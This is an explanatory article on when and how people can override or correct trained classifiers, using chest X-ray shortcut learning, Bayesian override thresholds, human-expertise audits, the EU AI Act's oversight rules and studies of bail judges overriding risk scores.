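# Overriding and Correcting Trained Classifiers

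## Trained classifiers and the points where a person can step in

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, photographs of birds into species, or chest X-rays by whether they show a disease. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on examples with known answers, adjusting the network until its answers match, rather than writing rules by hand. A trained network may be right most of the time and still make a mistake that the person using it can see. That person can replace the network's answer with their own. With the right tools, they can also correct an error the network made on the way to its answer, or have the network changed so that the mistake does not recur. These responses require different knowledge and carry different risks.

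Suppose a hospital runs its chest X-rays through a network trained to detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A patient arrives in the emergency department short of breath, and the network puts the probability of a collapsed lung at 0.30. The doctor looks at the same image and sees a collapse the network missed, visible as a faint line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall.

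### From pixels to a label

The X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, often through dozens of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its activations.

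Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, cut such a network in two at a chosen layer, which makes it easier to say where a person can step in. Write x for the image and z for the activations at the cut. One part of the network, h, turns the image into activations: z = h(x). The remaining part, g, turns the activations into an answer: ŷ = g(z). This second part is the readout. For a yes-or-no question it ends by computing a single score s and squeezing it into a probability:

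p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The emergency patient's X-ray got a score of −0.85, hence the 0.30.

Training finds the weights. For each batch of labelled X-rays, the computer measures the network's error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes that change. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual measure of error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label, measured in nats. The missed collapsed lung, which the network gave a probability of 0.30, has a loss of 1.20 nats. A score of 0.5 would have given a probability of 0.6225 and a loss of about 0.47 nats. Even odds would give a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the true label, and it grows without limit as the probability of that label nears zero.

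An end-to-end trained classifier is a network that engineers fit to images and final labels alone, without specifying any intermediate steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such networks with models that work through concepts, which are human-readable attributes of the input such as a bone spur in a knee or fluid in a lung. A radiologist using an end-to-end network has no direct way to check whether a bone spur affected its answer, or to tell it that a bone spur is present and see whether the answer changes.

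### Why the steps inside need not match a doctor's

A doctor looks for the edge of the lung because the disease shows there, but training does not favor a feature for that kind of reason. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error signal pushes a network's activations only in directions that reduce the error, so two features that reduce it equally are equally good choices. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that nothing requires a standard network's intermediate steps to be interpretable by people.

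Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that in one large public collection, most X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) contain a drain. A network can therefore do well on that collection by detecting drains instead of examining the lung's edge. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed and treated. A network that relies on drains will tend to miss emergency patients, who most need the diagnosis and don't have a drain yet.

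The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. Geirhos and colleagues mention another, a metal token that marks the hospital where staff took the X-ray. If one hospital has more pneumonia than another, the network can guess pneumonia fairly well by identifying the hospital, but this stops working when people use the network at a third hospital.

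Ordinary testing will not catch this, because engineers usually hold back a random share of the labelled images to measure performance, and those contain drains in the same proportions as the rest. The problem appears after a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, such as a move from a collection full of treated patients to an emergency department. To expose the shortcut, a tester needs images chosen to break the link between drains and collapsed lungs, such as collapsed lungs without drains and drains in patients whose lungs have re-expanded.

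Networks trained on the same data often have different faults. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. When a shortcut improves predictions on the training data beyond what the rest of the image allows, the network with the lowest loss has to use it. In other cases, several ways of classifying the images fit the data about equally well, and accidents of training, even the random numbers that set the initial weights, determine which one the network learns. Two networks may then score alike on held-back images but fail on different patients. So what a doctor has learned about the blind spots of last year's version may not hold for its replacement.

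Starting from a large pretrained network doesn't remove the problem either. Many hospitals' classifiers now consist of a small readout on top of a large network that someone else trained on many images. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that if the network's activations reveal a drain, and drains correlate with the label, the readout is likely to use that information.

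A drain may also show up in a network's activations without affecting its answer. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a network encodes from what it relies on. The network relies on the drain if its answer would change if the drain were removed and everything else in the image stayed the same. Someone planning a correction therefore cannot assume that changing a concept found inside the network will change its answer.

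### Measuring how good the answers are

Researchers often evaluate classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a network ranks cases. It is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen patient without one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. If two sick patients get 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the network correctly orders three of the four pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.75.

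A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so that among all patients given a probability of 0.30, about 30 in 100 have a collapsed lung. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a network can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. For example, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put even the sickest patients at under one per cent. Log loss depends on both ranking and calibration, and the true probabilities give the lowest log loss on average. A doctor interpreting one patient's probability of 0.30 depends more on calibration than on ranking.

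Shortcuts make a classifier's probabilities wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose that three quarters of the training X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, but only one quarter of those without a drain do. Kina and Petersen argue that a network calibrated on these data must start from a high probability when a drain is present and a low one when it is absent. In a setting where drains carry no information about the disease, its probabilities will be too high for patients with drains and too low for patients without them. These errors need not lower the overall AUROC on a test set full of treated patients. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that one cannot tell from high scores alone whether a model has learned clinically relevant features.

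### Four places to step in

The doctor who sees the lung's edge can override the network's final answer. An override replaces that answer with the person's own for one case and leaves the model unchanged. The doctor writes "collapsed lung" in the chart, but the network would still output 0.30 if it were run on the same X-ray again. The doctor doesn't need to understand how the network works, only to know the answer or at least have better grounds for it than the network's output provides.

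A person may be sure of one finding but unsure what it implies for the diagnosis. Laguna and colleagues note that a specialist might not simply override the model's prediction, because the link between findings and diagnosis can be non-linear and the user may not know it. A concept correction fits this situation better. The person sets a concept to the value they believe is true for one case, and the model recomputes its answer. This requires a model that reports concepts, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from them alone. For example, a doctor changes "visible lung edge" from absent to present, and the readout recomputes the score. If the score rises from −0.85 to 0.5, the probability goes from 0.30 to 0.62 and the log loss falls from 1.20 nats to 0.47.

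An override would have set the answer to "collapsed lung", whereas the corrected model's answer is still uncertain because its readout also weighs the other findings. This helps when the readout weighs findings sensibly, but if it gives most of its weight to the drain, correcting the finding about the lung's edge may barely change the answer. As Koh and colleagues stress, the correction changes a number inside the model, not the patient's body. It can improve the answer even when the concept is only a sign of the disease and not a cause, as long as the concept predicts the label.

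An end-to-end network has no entry for "visible lung edge" that a person could change, but its activations may contain this information in scattered form. Someone can train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations. The computer then searches for new activations z′ that stay close to the original z but from which the probe predicts "lung edge present", and passes them to the readout, which gives g(z′). Again the change affects only one case, since the weights stay the same and the next patient's X-ray produces new activations. The doctor supplies only the value of the concept, but someone must first train and check the probe on a set of X-rays labelled for that concept. Laguna and colleagues warn that if the activations do not track the concept, or the probe predicts it poorly, the edited answer is likely to be spurious and may be worse than the original.

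The last place a person can step in is the model itself. A repair is a change to a trained model that its makers intend to hold for all future cases. They may retrain only the readout g and leave h alone, or adjust weights throughout the network. A repair requires more knowledge than the other three interventions. Every network makes some errors, so one missed X-ray isn't enough to justify a repair. Someone has to show that the error recurs, describe the kind of case in which it does (collapsed lungs without drains, say), and usually collect labelled examples of that kind. They also have to check how the repair changes the model's other results. A crude repair that raised the score of every X-ray without a drain would catch the emergency patient but also send healthy people for needless scans. Such unintended changes in behaviour are called side effects. They matter more in a repair than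 in the other interventions because a mistaken override affects one patient, while a mistaken repair affects every patient whose X-ray has the features it mishandles, for as long as the model stays in use.

### Correcting the answer and correcting the reasoning

An override corrects the network's answer but not its reasoning. That may be all the patient needs, but faulty reasoning can also produce right answers, which nobody overrides. For example, another patient in the same hospital has a collapsed lung and a drain already in place. The network gives 0.95, and the doctor agrees. Yet the network may have relied on the drain, in which case the same fault produced the right answer here and the wrong answer for the emergency patient. A hospital that reviews only disagreements between doctors and the network will miss cases like this one.

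A person can also set a concept to its true value and get a worse answer, if the readout combines concepts badly. An edit to the activations can produce the right label by disturbing something unrelated to the lung. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the person has fixed the classifier's reasoning. Better evidence would come from changing the drain or the lung's edge separately and checking that the answer depends on the lung.

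### What makes an intervention informed

People can use any of the four interventions without a good reason. A doctor may intervene because they distrust computers in general, or because they remember an embarrassing error from last week on a different kind of image. An informed intervention is based on evidence about the specific case or on a known fault of the model.

Evidence about the case may be in the image, like the faint line at the lung's edge. It may also be private information, which the person has and the model does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, list examples for a radiologist, including the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use the term "side information"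 and give it as one reason experts can tell apart cases that look the same to an algorithm.

A doctor who knows that the network underrates collapsed lungs in patients without drains has a reason to think the 0.30 is too low. That justifies a closer look, but it does not show that this patient's lung has collapsed, since most patients without drains do not have a collapsed lung. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of joint human and machine decisions, describes oversight as a rule that takes in the input, the machine's prediction, the person's own expertise and the machine itself, and returns "accept" or "reject". Under this definition, a person can draw on both evidence about the case and knowledge of the machine's faults. The survey adds that in many cases the overseer has no access to the machine or does not take it into account. A doctor in that position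 has only evidence about the case, and can be right about many individual patients without ever finding out that the network relies on drains.

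## When overriding a prediction is justified

A doctor who is right about most patients can still be wrong about most of the patients on whom they and the network disagree, so the doctor's overall record is a poor guide to these cases. The emergency patient is one of them, since the doctor sees a collapsed lung and the network gives it a probability of only 0.30. If we assume for now that a missed collapse and a false alarm are equally bad, the doctor should override when their answer is more likely to be right than the network's, given the disagreement and everything else they know about the patient.

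### Who is right when the two disagree

Suppose half of the patients have a collapsed lung. The network is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and each is as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the doctor errs equally often whether the network is right or wrong. Then 1,000 patients divide up like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
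|---|---|---|
| Network right | 720 | 180 |
| Network wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the network disagree about 260 patients, or 26%. The doctor is right about only 80 of them, or 31%. Overriding the network at every disagreement would lower the accuracy of the final answers from 90% to 80%. If the doctor could identify those 80 patients and override the network only for them, accuracy would rise to 98%.

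The doctor needs a further cue to pick out the disagreements in which the doctor is right. Before the cue, the odds are 180 to 80 in the network's favor, or 2.25 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue would be if the doctor's answer were right than if the network's were. An override is therefore justified only if this ratio is more than 2.25. A ratio of 3 gives odds of 240 to 180 in the doctor's favor, so the doctor is right 57% of the time. The cue must also be independent of the evidence the doctor and the network have already used. For example, if the doctor's opinion came from the faint line at the lung's edge, that line can't also serve as the cue.

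For a network with accuracy a and a doctor with accuracy b, the cue has to exceed

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

which here is 9 ÷ 4. If the doctor is the more accurate of the two, this number falls below 1 and the doctor should override by default.

These results depend heavily on having equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the doctor will call 170 patients sick whom the network calls healthy, and will be right about 8 of them. The cue would then have to exceed 20 to 1 to justify overriding the network. The doctor will also call 90 patients healthy whom the network calls sick, and will be right about 72 of them, or 80%. When a disease is rare, a doctor therefore needs much less evidence to override a prediction that a patient is sick than a prediction that a patient is healthy.

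If the network reports a calibrated probability, the doctor can use that instead of its average accuracy. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 7 to 3 against a collapse, so the doctor's evidence has to favor a collapse by more than 2.33 to 1. At a probability of 0.02, it would have to favor one by more than 49 to 1. This calculation also works only if the doctor's evidence is independent of what the network detected in the image.

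### Shared mistakes

Two parties who look at the same X-ray probably do not make independent errors, since a blurred image may mislead both. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% and changes only the number of patients whom both get wrong.

| Both wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Doctor right | Cue must exceed | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 (33%) | 2 to 1 | 100% |
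| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 80 (31%) | 2.25 to 1 | 98% |
| 60 | 180 | 40 (22%) | 3.5 to 1 | 94% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | no cue is enough | 90% |

In every row, the network is right in 100 more disagreements than the doctor. Cases on which they agree add equally to both scores, so the whole gap in accuracy must come from the disagreements. The more accurate party is therefore right in most disagreements, however the errors overlap. The overlap does change how much the doctor could add.

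Hospitals can create overlap between the doctor's judgment and the network's by showing the doctor the network's answer first. A doctor who has just read "0.30" may search less carefully for the line at the lung's edge, in which case their agreement is no longer an independent second opinion. If they form their own estimate, it may already reflect the 0.30, and combining the two would count the network's answer twice.

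In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) examined data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Participants made an estimate alone, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was strictly more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those, or about one in nine of all predictions, the person's performance got worse after seeing the advice.

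The advice still helped on average. In Noti and Chen's experiment, with 1,096 online participants, people who always saw the advice after making their first estimate scored 0.770 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People without advice scored 0.719, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The participants were not judges, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But a doctor can easily write down an answer before looking at the network's, which gives the hospital a record of the doctor's independent judgment.

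### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that letting the most confident party decide can be less accurate than following the least accurate party, even when everyone's probabilities are calibrated. The paper considers fixed rules that turn the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, and calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases. Although this is a low standard, every reliable rule follows the same party every time, except where another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote therefore fail too. For any rule that sometimes goes against each party, the proof constructs a set of cases in which the rule does so at the wrong times.

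Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 95% probability of having a collapsed lung, and 95 of them have one. The doctor is perfectly calibrated on this group. But if the network agrees with the doctor about those 95 and disagrees about the other five, a doctor who overrides it because they are 95% sure will be wrong all five times. The 95% is accurate across all 100 patients but not among the five on whom the network disagrees.

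The theorem covers the worst case, and Peng and colleagues name two ways to avoid it. One is independence, which the first table assumed but nobody can guarantee for a doctor and a network. The other is data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the true outcomes. A hospital can collect this data by logging the doctor's first answer, the network's answer and the eventual diagnosis, then counting how often each was right when they disagreed. Without such data, collaboration is safe under the theorem only if one party decides and the other corrects only the errors it is certain about.

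### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known case of a justified override. A formula gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula included none, but nobody needs data to know that a person who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go to the movies.

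The override rule gives the same answer. The formula's odds are 9 to 1 that the professor goes. If a fresh broken leg is, say, 100 times more common among people who stay home than among people who go out, the odds become 9 to 100, and the probability falls to about 8%. If the professor merely sounded tired on the phone, and that is 1.5 times more common among people who stay home, the odds are still 6 to 1 that the professor goes. Both facts are private information, but only the broken leg justifies an override. Meehl thought people should very seldom depart from a formula unless the facts are as clear as a broken leg.

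*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge the risk to a patient who is bleeding in the stomach or intestines. The score uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but they are not one of the nine inputs, and the patient's electronic record may not mention them. A doctor can find out by asking. Similarly, the doctor with the emergency X-ray may know that the patient was stabbed in the chest an hour ago, which the network cannot take into account.

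### A known fault that applies to this patient

A doctor may have no extra facts about the patient but good reason to distrust the network on this kind of image. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) studied a simple version of this situation in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, where an algorithm recommends a price for gasoline and the station manager sets a cap. If the algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon and the station around the corner charges $4.80, the manager might cap the price at $5.00.

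They found that such a cap usually adds nothing when the algorithm keeps approaching the best decision as its data grow and the manager's knowledge stays the same. It can help, even with plenty of data, when the algorithm lacks knowledge of the field, such as what competitors charge, when it assumes the wrong form of relationship, such as a straight line when demand follows a curve, or when its data contain errors. A vague sense that algorithms make mistakes isn't enough to justify a cap. The detailed results concern prices and linear regression, so they don't show how often a cap would help an image classifier.

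In the hospital, the known fault is that the network relies on chest drains. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on patients without drains while the doctor's stays at 80%, again with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and independent errors. Per 1,000 such patients, the doctor is right in 240 disagreements and the network in 140. The doctor is therefore right in 63% of disagreements and should override the network without any further cue. But the fault has to apply to the case at hand. If the patient has a drain, the network's lower accuracy on patients without drains is no reason to distrust it.

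If the network's "no collapse" prediction carried no information about patients without drains, the doctor should rely on their own reading of the image and on how common collapsed lungs are among such patients.

### When one error costs more than the other

So far the doctor has been trying to be right as often as possible. But missing a collapsed lung may be much worse than ordering an unnecessary CT scan. Write p for the probability of a collapse, C_fn for the cost of a false negative (a missed collapse) and C_fp for the cost of a false positive (a needless scan). Scanning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and not scanning has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Scanning is cheaper when

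p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed collapse and a needless scan are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed collapse is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17.

The doctor can therefore fully accept the network's prediction of 0.30 and still order the scan. If the software prints "no collapse" for anything below 0.5, the hospital's records will show an override, although nobody disputed the prediction. When the consequences of a missed collapse and of an unnecessary scan are the same for every patient, lowering the software's cutoff makes more sense than relying on each doctor to remember to override it. Individual overrides make sense when these consequences differ between patients, for example because a scan's radiation is a bigger concern in pregnancy.

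The consequences of each kind of error also change the right decision in the first example. When the doctor sees a collapse and the network doesn't report one, the doctor is right only 31% of the time, but that is above the 17% threshold, so the doctor should still order the scan. In the opposite case, where the network reports a collapse and the doctor sees none, the probability of a collapse is 69%. To cancel the scan, the doctor would need a cue that favors a healthy lung by more than 11 to 1.

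Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, also conclude that a person's knowledge has value for a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. Suppose a needless scan has a loss of 1, a missed collapse has a loss of 5, and the emergency patient's probability of collapse is 0.30. If the doctor's knowledge lowers the probability to 0.20, scanning is still the right choice, so the decision doesn't change. If it lowers the probability to 0.10, the expected loss is 0.9 with a scan and 0.5 without one, so the doctor's knowledge reduces the expected loss by 0.4. They call this reduction boundary regret because it is the loss from sticking with the model's action after the evidence has crossed a boundary. They proved that its average equals the value of consulting the person.

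They then measured it on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. Adding a radiologist's reading to a network's prediction lowered log loss by 0.387 nats on average, a large improvement. Readings changed the best action for at least some patients in all 25 pairs with a threshold of 1/2, but in only 7 pairs with a threshold of 5/6. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and network disagreed most, 97.4% of readings had no estimated value for the decision. The "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of the other four radiologists, so the results reflect agreement among experts more than confirmed disease, but the dependence on the threshold does not depend on that choice.

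A hospital can use the same calculation to choose which X-rays to send for a second look. When the threshold was 1/2 and there was time to review one X-ray in ten, choosing cases by expected boundary regret gained more than twice as much as choosing at random. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold did nearly as well, and it doesn't require a model of the radiologist.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

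Doctors may have useful information that a model lacks and still be less accurate overall, because they use the other evidence badly. Comparing their accuracy with the model's therefore won't show whether they have such information. The test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* avoids this problem by comparing patients with the same model inputs.

Take two patients with identical inputs, and suppose the doctor admitted the first and sent the second home. If only the first turned out to need hospital care, swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If only the second did, swapping would make both right. A doctor who has no information beyond the inputs should produce the two kinds of pair equally often. The full procedure has four steps:

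1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Swap the doctor's decisions within each pair with probability one half, and repeat this many times to make many artificial datasets.
3. Calculate the doctor's error on the real data and on each artificial dataset.
4. Find the share of artificial datasets with an error as low as the real one. This is the p-value, and a small value is evidence that the doctor uses something outside the inputs.

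Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients with stomach or intestinal bleeding at three hospitals. They treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or go home and come back within 30 days. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Their decisions were correct 55% of the time. A rule that admits everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 was correct 60% of the time. It would have admitted 98% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors.

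Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have worsened the results in 42 pairs and improved them in only 2. If the doctors had no information beyond those inputs, a split this lopsided in their favor would occur less than once in ten billion times. The doctors clearly knew something that the nine inputs leave out, and no algorithm that uses only those inputs could replace that knowledge.

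That doesn't justify letting these doctors override the score whenever they like. A swap would have changed nothing in the other 956 pairs, and the test doesn't identify in advance which patients a doctor knows more about. The test's result can also be wrong if admission itself changes the outcome. The test is harder to apply to images because no two X-rays have the same pixels, but a hospital could pair patients who received the same probability from the network. The test would then show whether doctors add anything to that network's prediction, though a better network might extract the same information from the image.

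### Private information makes good advice harder to find

If doctors do know more than the network, its makers must decide what it should tell them. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, model this as a repeated game between a machine and a human on the same side. In each round, the machine receives some information and makes a recommendation. The human receives the recommendation and some private information, then chooses an action, and both players observe the result. Each player has a list of possible policies, which for the machine are ways of turning its information into a recommendation. Opacity means that neither player knows the other's list. The goal is to find the two policies that work best together, and regret is the reward the players lose during the search.

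Let T be the number of rounds, K the number of possible actions, and N₁ and N₂ the number of policies on the machine's and the human's lists. With neither private information nor opacity, the players can keep their expected regret to at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)). With either one, the worst-case regret is at least c√(TN₁) for some constant c, even if there are only two actions and the human never changes policy. This is because, in the worst case, the machine can only find out how good each way of advising is by trying it. If the human has one fixed policy and the machine's list grows from 100 policies to 10,000, the upper bound grows by about 40%, while the lower bound becomes ten times as large.

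The human can do nearly optimally by choosing which of the machine's policies to run and learning from the results, with a regret of at most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)). The problem becomes much easier if the ranking of the machine's policies doesn't depend on what the human does. A fixed rule that assigns each case to either the doctor or the machine meets this condition, because each can then improve separately.

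These are worst-case results for perfectly rational players, and they don't predict how much a real hospital would lose. But they undermine the assumption that the most accurate network must also be the most useful to doctors. A hospital choosing between three networks should test each one together with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and von Luxburg note that researchers often do this already, and that without further assumptions it is close to the best anyone can do.

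### How much freedom to allow

The strongest evidence for restricting overrides comes from Meehl's own field. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl discussed 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgment with statistical prediction. No more than 5% favored the clinicians. Human judgment also varies for reasons unrelated to the case. Alur and colleagues mention research showing that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. A person who can override freely adds this noise to the final decision, and if the model is more accurate than the person, it is right more often when they disagree.

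The argument for keeping discretion is that the model is better only on average. Its advantage can disappear after a distribution shift, and it can err when it lacks a relevant fact. The emergency doctors could distinguish between patients whom the score could not, even though their 55% accuracy would have made them look like good candidates for replacement. Alur and colleagues add that there are often normative reasons to prefer a human decision maker, which accuracy tests cannot settle.

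Meehl's count compares clinicians working alone with formulas working alone, so it is little evidence about a clinician who follows the formula by default and departs from it only in broken-leg cases. That arrangement seems best where the model has the better record on the cases at hand. A hospital could support it by having doctors write down the fact or known fault behind each override, then checking how those patients fared. This rule would block some good overrides by doctors who sense that something is wrong but can't say what. We can't tell how many from the emergency-room data, because the test detects whether doctors had extra information, not whether they could have put it into words. How well judges, doctors and child-protection workers choose their overrides in practice is a separate question.

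### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems but does not specify when they should. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be supplied in a form that lets its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, decide in any particular situation not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

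As of December 2026 these requirements do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, sets 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the X-ray network would probably come under the 2028 date. If the network is already in use by then, the requirements will apply only once its makers significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

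## How well people override in practice

In one large American city, nine out of ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. In a Wisconsin trial, however, the judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the algorithm would have. The evidence from child protection and medicine is just as divided. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons and because the people in them differed in what else they knew about the case.

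Most of this evidence concerns simple risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in bail and sentencing, reports that most criminal risk tools now in use rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. A typical tool adds up points for a defendant's age, past arrests and pending charges. In studies of six such tools for pretrial decisions, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank defendants better than chance but make many mistakes.

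### Bail judges and a points score

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

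Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The software recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

A judge might override the tool because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they think its risk scores are wrong. Only the second kind of override tests the judge's skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

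Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same figures for both groups in the journal version of the paper. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, with a standard error of 14 points.

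Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% later committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that the judges were not detaining the riskiest people.

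### Outcomes that nobody observes

To make this comparison, the researchers had to estimate how often detained defendants would have missed court if released, since the algorithm would have released some of them. Using only the defendants whom judges released could bias the result, because judges may have detained the others for good reasons that don't appear in the data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they are studying determines which outcomes they can observe. It also arises in hospitals, where a patient who goes home without a scan may never get a definite diagnosis.

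Angelova and colleagues estimated the misconduct rate among defendants an algorithm would release by using the way the court assigned cases. A defendant's judge depended on who was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. For example, among defendants with scores at or below some cutoff, judges who release 80% might see misconduct in 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see it in 14%. A straight line through these two points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. An algorithm with that cutoff would release exactly this group. Repeating the calculation for many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

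The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. It only has to extend a short distance, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and allowing for any outcome among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If the researchers had ignored how cases were assigned and tried every assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

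### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges were not just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise.

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the top 10% reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others, whom they called high-skill. The high-skill group is larger than the top 10% and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, gender, race and political party made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely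 to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how well they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. High-skill judges did better than their model, so the other facts they considered must have helped. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, and would have done better by applying their usual habits to the algorithm's inputs alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from an earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model that imitated the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

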